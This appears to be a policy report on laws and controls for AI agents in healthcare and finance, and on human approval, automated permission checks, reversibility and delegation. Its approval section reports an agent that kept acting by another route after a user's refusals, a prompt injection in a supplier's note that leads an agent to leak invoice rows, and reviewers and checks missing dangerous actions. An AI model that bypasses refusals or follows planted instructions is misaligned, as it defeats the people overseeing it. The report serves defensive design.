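The main US federal rules on health records, made under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), bind most healthcare providers, health insurers and companies that handle records for them. HIPAA does not forbid an agent from reading a patient's record, but its "minimum necessary" standard requires organisations to make reasonable efforts to limit the information to what the purpose needs. A hospital must also identify which categories of information each role needs. An agent that sends appointment reminders, for example, needs names, times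 and phone numbers, but not diagnoses.

This standard does not apply when one provider asks another for records to treat a patient. HIPAA makes this exception so that missing information doesn't endanger patients. A doctor may need a complete history, and an agent that prepares it could lawfully receive far more than the reminder agent. The hospital may still want to limit the agent to the patient the doctor is about to see, because the agent might follow an instruction planted in a referral letter.

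HIPAA's security rules require a unique identifier for each user of systems that hold electronic records, and a way to record and examine what happens in those systems. An agent that uses a nurse's login undermines both requirements. If an outside supplier runs the agent and handles records on a hospital's behalf, the hospital also needs a contract with the supplier, called a business associate agreement, before sharing any patient data.

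Refusing access can break the law too. Federal rules on "information blocking" prohibit healthcare providers from unreasonably interfering with legitimate access to electronic health information, with exceptions for privacy and security. If a patient uses an agent to request their own records, a general objection to agents may not be enough reason for the hospital to refuse.

### Resilience, payments and models in finance

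The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and most other financial firms since January 2025. It has no separate rules for agents, but it covers them as part of a firm's technology, and it also covers the outside suppliers they usually depend on. Firms must limit access to systems and data to what legitimate, approved functions require. They must also keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers and report major incidents. Where a supplier supports a critical or important function, the firm must have a workable way to leave that supplier. A bank that lets a supplier's agent handle payment queries therefore has to plan for the agent becoming unavailable as well as for its mistakes.

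Under separation of duties, an older control, the employee who enters a payment may not also approve it, so fraud takes two people and a second person may catch an honest error. This requirement comes less from any one statute than from general duties to maintain internal controls, which auditors and supervisors examine. In the United States, for example, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires listed companies to assess their controls over financial reporting.

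An agent that can add a supplier, enter its invoice and release the money combines jobs that accountants keep apart. Splitting the work between two agents helps only if they are independent. If both use the same model and read the same forged email, they may well make the same mistake, and an administrator who controls both could bypass the separation alone. It is safer for the agent to prepare the payment and for a person, or a payment system with its own fixed checks, to release it.

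US bank supervisors have further guidance on model risk, the risk of losses from models that are wrong or misused. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, asked banks to keep an inventory of their models, have people independent of the developers validate them, and monitor them in use. They also asked for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from people with the knowledge and standing to get a model changed.

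The 2011 definition of a model centred on quantitative estimates, such as the probability that a borrower will default. An agent that closes a customer's account without estimating anything does not fit that definition well. Agents are also harder to validate, because a supplier may replace the underlying model a month after the bank tested it. A bank should check whether its supervisor's current text covers agents. If it does not, the bank still has to manage the risk, and independent testing and effective challenge are still sensible ways to do that.

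### Who answers for an agent's actions

An agent can't be sued, fined or dismissed, so the law holds a person or an organisation responsible. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a passenger had relied on wrong advice about bereavement fares from the airline's website chatbot. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and ordered the airline to compensate the passenger. It was a small claim about a chatbot that could only answer questions, and the ruling doesn't bind courts elsewhere. Still, a company that gives an agent the power to act is unlikely to have a better defence.

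In an interview with Zorz, Raghu Nandakumara of the security company Illumio says that deploying an agent never transfers accountability, so "the vendor is never the answer". This is a useful warning to buyers, but it is too broad as a statement of law. Under the AI Act, providers have their own duties and can be fined. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, also lets people who suffer certain kinds of harm claim against the makers of defective software. A deployer may be able to recover some of its costs from a supplier under their contract, but it usually can't use that contract to escape its own duties to customers or regulators.

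Nandakumara says financial regulators have gone furthest in expecting a named person within the organisation to be accountable for AI outcomes, and cites the UK's senior managers regime and the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA). The UK regime gives senior managers defined areas of responsibility. If a firm breaks the rules in one of those areas, regulators can take action against the responsible manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. Australia's Financial Accountability Regime, which APRA runs jointly with the securities regulator, works similarly. It has covered banks since March 2024, and insurers and pension funds since March 2025.

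Both regimes assign responsibility for parts of a business more than for individual pieces of software, so a bank has to decide whose area an agent belongs to. This is easy for an agent that reconciles accounts in the finance department. An agent that reads complaints, issues refunds and corrects customer records could fall into three managers' areas, and each might reasonably think another was watching it.

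Making a person accountable for an agent gives the organisation someone to blame, but it doesn't make accidents less likely unless that person can control the agent. A manager who is accountable for the refunds an agent issues should be able to find out what it is doing, narrow its access and have it stopped. The manager should also have agreed to each extension of its permissions.

### Guidance that organisations may ignore

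The guidance on agents from the six Five Eyes agencies is voluntary. The US cyber security agency's announcement, CISA (2026), describes its contents as recommendations, so a company breaks no rule by ignoring them. Singapore's framework for agentic AI is also voluntary, but companies remain responsible for their agents under Singapore's ordinary laws.

In the United States, NIST began an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 to encourage industry standards for agents, including standards for how they identify themselves and prove what they are authorised to do. Such standards are voluntary unless a law, regulator or contract requires them.

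Voluntary documents can still have legal effects. A customer may write them into a contract, and an insurer may ask about them before it offers cover. After an accident, a court deciding whether a company took reasonable care may ask why the company disregarded published advice from the security agencies of five governments.

The AI Act formalises this effect for some standards. If a high-risk system conforms to a harmonised standard (one prepared at the Commission's request and listed in the EU's official journal), the law presumes that the system meets the requirements the standard covers. The European standards bodies missed deadlines for these standards in April and August 2025. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, they had by then published one, on quality management for providers, and were still developing the rest.

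The Commission's classification guidelines, published as a draft in May 2026, will not be binding even in their final version, because only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But they show how the Commission reads the law, so a company that disagrees should at least write down why.

### Lawful, compliant on paper and safe

An agent can be lawful, well documented or safe without being either of the other two. For example, a furniture designer might give an agent full control over the only copy of the firm's drawings. This probably breaks no law, because the files belong to the firm and contain no personal data. But the firm has no policy, log or backup, and one bad command could put it out of business.

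A lender's policy might require a person to review every loan refusal that an agent proposes. If the reviewer receives 400 refusals a day and approves them all without opening the files, the lender is making automated decisions while recording them as human ones. Applicants then have no real chance to contest the results, and people who could repay a loan are turned away. The lender is probably breaking Article 22 of the GDPR.

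The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns about teams that point to an organisation chart as proof of oversight. It would look instead for a named reviewer with authority to decide, a defined trigger for intervening, an escalation route and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally. It also finds that many mid-sized companies have a policy on keeping logs but can't show that it covers the AI system in question, or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs.

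A US clinic that asks a supplier's agent to summarise patients' records without a signed business associate agreement breaks HIPAA as soon as it shares the first record. This is true even if the agent reads one record at a time in an isolated environment, can send information only to the treating doctor, and deletes its copy afterwards, and the doctor checks each summary against the record. Although the arrangement may never harm a patient, the clinic should stop it until the contract is in place, partly because the contract would oblige the supplier to report a breach that the clinic might otherwise never hear about.

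### Whether heavy regulation is a reason to wait

Some organisations might decide to wait until the rules settle, because most of the EU's technical standards don't exist yet and a bank that builds its controls now may have to rebuild them. Clancy (2026), in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*, reports that banks were glad of the delay, though they still had to tell customers about chatbots from August.

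But the delay may not bring very different rules. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the amendment's changes are more cosmetic than real and mainly give Brussels more time. Raposo thinks the high-risk duties are excessive and wanted them cut. If this reading is right, organisations already know most of what they will have to do in December 2027. The law firm Steptoe advises them to use the extension to assess their systems and fix gaps. Steptoe has a commercial interest in giving this advice, but finding out which agents a company has, what they are for and who oversees them would be worth doing even if Parliament postponed the rules again.

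Most of these rules apply to a task or a type of data rather than to a whole organisation. A hospital can let an agent test its software on invented patients, and a bank can have one summarise newly published regulations. Neither use involves real patients' records or decisions about customers, so being in a heavily regulated sector is a weak reason to delay either one.

An organisation should wait when a particular legal condition is missing. It should not deploy an agent that refuses loans if none of the exceptions in Article 22 applies, or let a supplier's agent read patients' records before the contract is in place. If it plans to use a high-risk system beyond December 2027, it should be reluctant to depend on a supplier that can't explain how people will oversee the system or obtain its logs. In each case, the organisation can check whether the condition has been met.

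### Whether regulated firms are better prepared

Regulated firms start with some advantages. A hospital that complies with HIPAA already gives each user an identity and records what they do. A bank under DORA has a register of technology suppliers and a procedure for reporting incidents. Under Article 26 of the AI Act, a bank that follows the governance rules in financial services law is deemed to meet the duty to monitor a high-risk system, and it can keep the system's logs with its existing records. The bank must still assign competent people to oversee the system, and it must suspend use of the system if it presents a risk.

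But existing procedures that satisfy the law may not work for agents. Most Australian government bodies had good compliance ratings but far fewer reached a sound technical standard, which shows that compliance doesn't guarantee technical soundness. A firm with long experience of regulation may also be better at producing convincing documents, which makes its weaknesses harder to find.

An agent can defeat an established control such as separation of duties. Suppose a bank's payment system requires one user to enter a transfer and a different user to approve it. If one employee lets an agent enter payments through their account and another lets the same agent approve payments through theirs, the agent can approve a transfer it entered itself. The system accepts the payment because the two users are different, and the audit log records that two people checked it. An unregulated firm with no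 such rule would at least know that nobody had checked the payment. Once the bank realises that two users may no longer be two people, it can repair the control by giving the agent its own identity and refusing any approval that comes from it.

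## Human approval as a condition of wider access

Organisations often give an agent wider access on the condition that a person approves its actions. An agent that can change any customer's record seems much less dangerous if an employee must click "allow" before each change. Software outside the model can reliably hold each action until the employee responds, but the protection then depends on the employee's decision.

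The reviewer must see the request before the action takes effect, understand what the action would do, pay attention to the request, and be able to refuse it. If any of these conditions is not met, the organisation has given the agent wider access with little protection.

### Seeing, understanding and refusing

Many requests for approval never reach a person. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files. User review contributed to 105 of them, and in 80 of those, users had let the agent act without asking. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June, about half of active users of the command-line version of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, had written rules that approved some commands in advance, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off.

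An agent can also ask for approval too late. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes a request made only after an irreversible action as notification rather than control.

Users may not understand an approval request even when it arrives in time. Most approval prompts in working products show a raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). If the command runs a script, the user can't tell from it what the script does. Anthropic decided that office workers using Cowork shouldn't have to judge such commands, and gave that agent fixed boundaries instead. Even people with expertise can't always judge whether an action is risky. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) compared reviewers' labels for 125 deliberately difficult actions and found that the reviewers agreed only moderately on which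 were risky.

Refusing an agent's requests is harder when a deadline is close. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?*. One said that with three hours left to deliver something, "I'm not going to read anything". Another had refused several requests, after which the agent stopped asking and continued by a different method, and the practitioner couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the refusals.

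### The 1,053-tester study

Anthropic tested the remaining premise, attention, in a controlled study published in August 2026. It paid 1,053 professional testers, through a research vendor, to do coding work in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the command did no damage.

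The testers blocked 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Human performance also fell during a session, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The check's rate did not change with the length of the session. Anthropic's counts allow a full comparison:

| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
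| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the tester and the check would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the check alone. Testers caught about 5% of the commands the check missed, so they did little to make up for its mistakes.

Anthropic has an interest in this result because it was making the automated check the default, and the check lets its agent work longer without interruption. The testers were working on a stranger's test project, and developers may read more carefully when their own company's database is about to be deleted. Anthropic doesn't explain how it chose when each tester saw the command, so part of the fall from 17% to 5% could be due to quick, careless testers getting through more prompts. The study scored only dangerous commands, so it can't show how often the check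 blocks harmless ones.

For these reasons, 13.6% is a poor estimate of what a particular organisation's staff would catch. But the testers were professionals who knew someone was evaluating them, and more than five in six approved a clearly dangerous command. Approval fatigue, the decline in attention as requests pile up, explains only part of this, since testers missed most of the commands even early in a session.

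### Approvals and harm in everyday use

Claude Code's users approve 97% of requests for individual actions. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so the high rate doesn't prove that users are careless. In a survey of 107 practitioners by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, but 20.6% said they approved by default and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. People tend to overstate how careful they are, so practitioners may be less careful than they reported.

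The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. Users see plans less often than commands, and plans describe the work in ordinary language, so they may be easier to judge. But many users probably reject plans because they want a different design, so the 39% doesn't measure how often they catch dangerous plans. Users who approve a plan also haven't checked the commands that will carry it out. A manager may rightly approve a plan to archive inactive customers and never see that the command uses the wrong cut-off date.

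Anthropic also looked for harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged, from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious unintended harm, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of sessions with the automated check.

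This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment. Users chose their own mode, and some may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work. The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions, so they don't show how often either mode causes harm overall.

### Reviewers who did better

People caught much more in a study that did not involve Anthropic. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated agent through a day of email, travel and purchases. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond the assigned task. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of those actions.

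The conditions favoured the reviewers. They read plain descriptions that included the recipient or the amount of money, they had only 18 decisions to make, and more than a third of the actions exceeded the task. They still approved two in five of these excessive actions. Some of these approvals were probably deliberate, since 88% of reviewers allowed an unrequested call to confirm a flight but only 21% allowed a public post about the trip.

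In a second group, a model handled eight routine actions itself and referred the other ten to the participant, including all seven that went beyond the task. Participants approved those seven 46% of the time, so fewer, better-chosen prompts were not enough to make people refuse consistently.

A third group wrote standing rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They mostly chose to have the agent ask each time, then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions it asked about. This group blocked less than the other two, although the difference from the second group was not statistically reliable after correcting for multiple comparisons.

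### Automated review of actions

An automated check doesn't tire, but it has to work out what the user has authorised. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system that lets low-risk operations, such as reading files, run without review. A separate model judges riskier actions using the user's messages and the agent's proposed tool calls. It doesn't see the agent's explanations, because a persuasive justification could mislead it. A quick first pass errs towards blocking, and a slower second pass reconsiders whatever the first one blocked.

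In Anthropic's tests of this earlier version, the two passes wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents. They missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone further than the user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but treated a vague request as consent. Anthropic later strengthened the check with help from Apollo Research, a safety company, and the check's miss rate on synthetic attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

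In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found far higher miss rates when requests were ambiguous. They tested the permission checks in three coding agents, including Claude Code, and the checks approved between 54% and 93% of the actions outside the intended scope. In one task, a user asked the agent to delete old experiment files without saying that colleagues' files were off limits. The agent proposed deleting a colleague's file, and the check approved it.

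For 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, neither the request nor the earlier tool outputs contained the rule that the action broke. The researchers added the missing rules and reran the checks on the same actions. Miss rates fell to 8–26%, from 67–92% in a repeat of the original test, and the checks also blocked fewer legitimate actions. When the agents repeated the whole tasks with the rules stated, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs.

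The benchmark was deliberately ambiguous, and the added rules came from its answer key, so they were more complete than most users' instructions would be. Even so, the results limit what anyone can conclude from Anthropic's 89%. That figure covers commands that were obviously dangerous, whereas the subscription renewal in OpenAI's invoice example looked like an ordinary payment. A human reviewer who hadn't been told the limits of the agent's authority would also have difficulty judging such a payment.

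### Few gates, at consequential actions

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies advise that system designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when an action needs approval. This makes sense because an agent that misjudges an action may also misjudge whether to ask about it. The agencies say agents should never take high-impact actions without prior human approval. They recommend checkpoints for actions where a mistake would have serious consequences, such as resetting a system, sending data out of the network or deleting critical records. They would also hold any request to delete logs until a person reviews it.

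The agencies suggest classifying actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility to decide which ones need human approval. In systems with several agents, they want high-stakes actions to require a person's approval as well as agreement among the agents.

Anthropic's study is consistent with this advice. The testers answered a stream of requests about coding work, while the agencies want people to review the actions that could do serious damage. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems a business runs on. Anthropic's automated check missed about one dangerous command in nine, too many for it to be the only protection for a live database. An automated check also cannot replace a person where the law requires human oversight.

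Suppose an agent looks after customer accounts and proposes 300 actions a day. An employee who spent 30 seconds on each would need two and a half hours, and by the end would probably be approving almost everything. But perhaps 280 of the actions only read a record or save a draft, 17 make changes that the system can reverse, and three close an account or send a file outside the company. The company can use constrained tools to limit the reading and drafting, and an automated check and a history of edits to handle the reversible changes. The employee can then spend ten minutes on each of the remaining three and finish in half an hour.

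A sandbox can make many approval requests unnecessary by limiting the harm an agent's actions can do. Claude Code's sandbox lets the agent write files inside its workspace but blocks network access by default. Anthropic says the sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%.

Sending more actions to a person for approval can make a system less safe. Turan modelled a reviewer who tires as requests accumulate, and found that safety was highest when the system referred only some actions to the reviewer. Turan did not test this with people, but the result fits the decline that Anthropic measured.

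Having fewer approval gates is risky because nobody reviews an action that the designers wrongly classified as routine. Small actions can also add up, since 500 small refunds can cost as much as one large one. Requiring approval once the day's total reaches a set limit would cover this.

### Showing the effect and destination

A reviewer can read a request closely and still miss what is wrong with it. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) describe a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals. Instructions planted in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file and then ask to send the file to the auditor. The request looks fine because the auditor is an approved recipient and the file has an ordinary name.

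The researchers showed requests to 80 volunteers, who made 960 decisions. Half the requests were unsafe, and each volunteer used one of four displays.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The exact action, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
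| The same facts, organised around the action's overall effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. The final drop, from 32.5% to 24.2%, may be due to chance. Reviewers with the fuller displays also refused slightly more legitimate requests, so part of the improvement may come from greater caution towards all requests.

In the invoice example, the fourth display quotes the user's restriction, names the file, and states that it contains raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor, with links to the supporting events. These details come from a separate monitor's record, so the reviewer doesn't have to rely on the agent's own account. But the reviewer won't see anything the monitor misses. In a separate test, the monitor detected 89.2% of 120 violations.

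Salerno and colleagues also want the prompt to show whether and how the action can be undone. They suggest letting users distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach, which would have helped the practitioner whose agent carried on after several refusals. An approval should apply only to the exact action on the screen. If the recipient or the file changes afterwards, the agent should have to ask again.

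The right reviewer depends on the action. A database engineer can tell whether a command will change one supplier's bank details or all of them, but probably not whether the supplier has changed banks. Finance staff can check that by phone, so the approval request should go to them, even if the engineer is using the agent.

### Testing the reviewers

An organisation can't tell from its approval rate whether reviewers would stop a bad request. A rate of 97% might mean that reviewers are inattentive or that the agent rarely proposes anything wrong. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends putting known-bad requests into the queue and counting how many the reviewers catch. These test requests should have no real effect if approved, as in Anthropic's study.

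One recommendation is to set a maximum workload for each reviewer and to slow the agents or add staff when requests exceed it. Reviewers need the authority to stop an agent and reverse its work, because someone who can only approve requests has little control. If nobody answers a request, the action should stay blocked.

If a test shows that reviewers catch 80% of bad requests, requiring their approval makes harm less frequent, but the one bad request in five that they miss can do as much damage as before. Approval can therefore justify wider access when the organisation could recover from an occasional wrong decision. If a single wrong approval could put the organisation out of business, it should remove the agent's ability to take that action or add another enforced limit.

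Reviewers may also get worse over the years. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that prolonged use of automation erodes the skills that oversight requires, and they call for rotating reviewers and maintaining their expertise. Much of their evidence comes from other kinds of automation, but the concern is reasonable. Reid and colleagues suggest that people keep doing some of the work themselves. A finance clerk who still handles some changes of bank details is more likely to notice when one looks wrong.

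## How the criteria combine in a decision

An organisation may find that its security is good, the task is hard and the law allows the use. It must then combine these findings into one decision. Depending on the requirement, it can treat a criterion as a gate, so that failing it means refusal, or as a factor that strengths elsewhere can offset.

### Gates and trade-offs

A legal prohibition overrides the other criteria. If no exception in the GDPR lets a lender automate its refusals, a more reliable agent or a bigger saving won't make automated refusals lawful. Lavi (2026), in *The Pre-Action Legitimacy Gap in AI Systems*, calls a decision non-compensatory if no number of satisfied conditions can make up for a failed one. In Lavi's example, an AI system proposes suspending a user's account. Repeated flags, earlier suspicious activity and the model's confidence push the score over the threshold,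 but nobody has checked whether the signals come from a compromised device. A scoring system would suspend the account anyway, while Lavi's rule blocks the suspension until someone has checked.

With gates, a manager who wants a project also can't argue that its benefits make up for a missing contract. If the project is refused, the manager knows what needs fixing.

Reversible effects can offset task complexity, though. Complex tasks are more likely to fail, but a failure does less harm if it can be undone. If every criterion were a gate, complexity would need a pass mark, and one strict enough to keep agents away from long, intricate work on a live system would also rule out converting 2,000 test scripts on a disposable copy.

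An organisation needs a minimum level of security maturity before it gives an agent access. For example, an agent should not edit customer records that nobody could restore. Above that minimum, better security can compensate for a less reliable agent.

Using one weighted score for both kinds of requirement causes problems. *AURA* (2025), a framework for scoring agents' risks, adds up risks across several dimensions, so low risks can hide a high one, although an optional measure flags risk concentrated in one or two places. If a company gives legal compliance 30% of the marks, security 40% and the task 30%, and grants access at 60%, an agent with no marks for legal compliance and full marks for the rest would score 70% and get access.

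Besanson (2026), in *One Gate Is Not Enough*, gives the exact condition for this failure. A weighted sum can admit something that one control has vetoed if and only if the pass mark is no higher than the largest total available without one of the controls. In this example that total is 70%, so any higher pass mark would preserve every veto. Lavi had argued that no choice of weights could preserve them without turning the score into a set of hard constraints. But a pass mark that high is clumsy, because it would also reject an agent that scored 70% on all three criteria. It is simpler to check the gates first and use weights only to choose among the options that pass, a use that Besanson accepts.

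A change that satisfies one requirement can break another. In one of Besanson's examples, a control replaces a faulty unit price, which changes the value of the order and may push it over the agent's spending limit. To pass a security review, a hospital might start logging every record its agent reads, which would create a store of patient data that its privacy review didn't cover. The hospital should then repeat both reviews.

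### Expected benefit and expected loss

For the factors that do offset one another, a simple rule is to grant access if the expected benefit exceeds the probability of failure times the resulting loss, plus the cost of controls. IMDA similarly treats task complexity and autonomy as affecting how likely a failure is, and access to sensitive data and the reversibility of actions as affecting how bad it would be.

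Suppose an agent would save a company 200,000 a year, a serious failure would cost 5 million, and the company can only put the yearly probability of one between 0.2% and 20%. Basic controls cost 20,000 a year. For another 40,000, the company could enforce limits that cap the loss at 500,000. The figures are invented.

| | Loss of 5 million | Loss capped at 500,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss at 0.2% | 10,000 | 1,000 |
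| Expected loss at 20% | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Cost of controls | 20,000 | 60,000 |
| Net result at 0.2% | Gain of 170,000 | Gain of 139,000 |
| Net result at 20% | Loss of 820,000 | Gain of 40,000 |
| Break-even probability | 3.6% | 28% |

Without the cap, access is worth granting only if the yearly probability of a serious failure is below 3.6%, and the company doesn't know whether it is. It would be slow to find out from experience, because even at 20% the agent has a four-in-five chance of avoiding a serious failure in its first year. With the cap, access is worth granting at any probability in the range.

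The cap is worth its cost only if the probability of failure exceeds about 0.9%. If the true probability were 0.2%, the company would be 31,000 a year better off without it. Making failures ten times rarer would reduce the expected loss by as much as the cap does, but the company would have to take the lower probability largely on trust, whereas it can test a cap by trying to exceed it.

The cap has to cover the total loss. A payment limit of 25,000 a day keeps losses to 500,000 only if someone notices the problem within 20 working days, and it does not limit the harm from customer data the agent might leak. The company should also count only the extra benefit of the access under discussion. If that access would save 200,000 and much narrower access would save 180,000, the extra benefit is 20,000.

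*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies similar reasoning to the share of an agent's actions that people should review. Its model compares the cost of reviewing an action with the expected harm of leaving it unreviewed, which grows as errors spread through other unreviewed actions. When that harm starts at about a third of the review cost, the cheapest policy leaves 78% of actions unreviewed. The share falls to 8% when the harm starts at four-fifths of the review cost, and to zero once it exceeds the review cost. The model is conceptual, not based on data, and it assumes that review prevents the harm. Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, so real reviews would prevent less harm than the model assumes.

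### What the sum leaves out

The agent's user would not have counted the harm to the person who lost a place on the gym's waiting list. A company can count the compensation it expects to pay, but that understates the harm if most victims never find out or never complain. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends giving affected outsiders a way to challenge what an agent did, so that a customer can correct a record without access to an employee's agent console. These challenges also help the company learn about losses it had left out.

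Some losses are too serious to weigh against savings. If a hospital put a price on a delayed cancer diagnosis, a large enough saving would justify causing one. A firm with reserves of 2 million can't treat a 1% annual chance of losing 5 million as a cost of 50,000 a year, because the loss would bankrupt it and end any further savings. In both cases, the organisation should first rule out access that could cause the unacceptable loss, then weigh the expected costs and benefits of the remaining options.

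Attackers can also change the probability of a loss. An agent that can pay invoices is a more attractive target for forged ones than an agent that only reads them, so wider access may increase both the size of a loss and its likelihood. An attacker who finds a prompt injection that works can quickly reuse it. Past failure rates are therefore a poor guide for any action worth attacking, and the organisation should ask whether it could bear the capped loss if an attack succeeded.

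According to A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems*, the six Five Eyes agencies want organisations to put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency until security practices and testing methods mature. That order is reasonable while the possible loss is large and its probability unknown, but it is harder to defend for an agent whose worst failure would waste an afternoon's work.

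### Effects that can be undone

Reversibility can justify giving an agent a difficult task, so it matters whether the organisation could undo the agent's mistakes. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three requirements for restoring an earlier state exactly. A full record of that state must exist. Whoever is acting must already be able to write it back without help. And no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed state. An audit log may meet only the first of these requirements.

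Waghmare and Sufi rated 536 agent tools by how recoverable their effects are. Of these, 333 change nothing. Of the other 203, only 31 allow exact restoration, while 115 fall into the least recoverable class, which includes deliberately sending content to outsiders. These ratings are drafts, and people can reasonably disagree about them. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the tools with an AI model's help, 75 ratings matched the draft and 67 were more pessimistic. An organisation should therefore test recovery in its own systems before relying on a rating.

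Undoing a mistake can also cause new damage. In Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, restoring a saved copy of a file erased what someone else had since written in it.

A reversible action can still do serious harm before it is reversed. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026) describes an agent that responds to cyber attacks. On its own, it can take only reversible steps, such as isolating an email, and a person must authorise anything permanent. The system also simulates each step first, because quarantining the only active DNS server, which computers use to find one another by name, could disrupt the whole network until someone reversed it.

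Organisations should assess human approval and reversibility separately, because in the expected-loss calculation approval lowers the probability of a loss and reversibility lowers its size. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) treats reversibility as depending on the action and how hard it is to roll back in practice, whoever authorises it, so approval doesn't make an action reversible. Organisations also shouldn't rely on agent software to make actions reversible. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, found that rollback was the rarest capability, and rarer still for outside effects such as payments.

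IMDA reports how Dayos, which sells an agent platform, combined these factors for its own IT support. Dayos scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, with only the user confirming. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer must approve the fix. The agent doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

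Dayos lets the factors offset one another for most requests, but the most dangerous must also pass a separate check. Its rating of access requests as fully reversible looks doubtful, because an employee who gets into the wrong folder may copy the contents before anyone withdraws the access.

### Two theories of delegation

In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev and colleagues define intelligent delegation as a series of decisions that allocate a task and transfer authority, responsibility and accountability. It includes clear roles, limits and intentions, and ways for the parties to establish trust. Much of the framework concerns trade-offs among cost, speed, quality, privacy and uncertainty. The delegator should look for a Pareto-optimal choice, meaning that no alternative would improve one of these without worsening another.

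The framework also requires that a task's result be verifiable before anyone delegates the task. If verification is too difficult, the task should be divided further until each part can be checked. For financial transactions and health data, the framework requires checks that agents can't skip to save time or money.

Reversibility helps determine the type of permission. An agent can hold standing permissions for routine, low-stakes tasks whose effects are easily reversed. In high-stakes fields, it should get access only when a task needs it and until the task ends, with human approval where appropriate. If a reversible sub-task fails, the system may hand it to another agent automatically, but a failure in an irreversible, critical task should stop the work or bring in a person. The paper is a design proposal without experiments or formal results. It sets no thresholds, so it can help an organisation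 choose a type of permission but not decide how much loss to accept.

Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, is more formal and addresses a different danger, that several agents with modest permissions could together do something nobody intended. The theory places a company's resources on a tree, with the whole company at the top and divisions, departments and teams below. The distance between two actions on different resources is

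d = F × 2^−(2D + 1)

where D is the depth of the smallest unit containing both resources (0 for the whole company) and F is a multiplier from 1 to 2 that rises with their sensitivity. Parisel calls this distance a "blast radius", but it measures how far authority stretches across the company, not how much harm an agent could do.

One agent can influence another if it writes to something the other reads, or if the two can communicate directly, and if the distance their actions span reaches a threshold the company has chosen. An agent's effective autonomy consists of its own actions plus those of every agent it can influence, directly or through others. A system satisfies least autonomy only if all three of these conditions hold:

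- No agent's effective autonomy spans more than a set distance.
- The company has explicitly allowed every link through which one agent influences another.
- No group of agents combines powers that should stay apart, as when one can approve what another then gets access to.

Parisel proves that the distance between resources is an ultrametric, which means that among any three resources, the two largest distances are equal. The proof works because each level of the tree changes the distance fourfold while sensitivity can at most double it. A sensitive label therefore can't make two resources in one team further apart than two in different divisions. Parisel also shows that lowering the influence threshold, which makes the analysis stricter, never removes a dangerous combination.

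In Parisel's invented company, one agent makes wire transfers and writes to a queue of signing authorisations. A second agent reads that queue and has access to a software release in the engineering department. Their actions are 0.21875 apart (1.75 × 1/8), within the limit of 0.5, and the company has allowed the link. The pair still fails the third condition, because the first agent's authorisation can open the release to the second agent. A review of each agent's permissions separately could easily have missed this.

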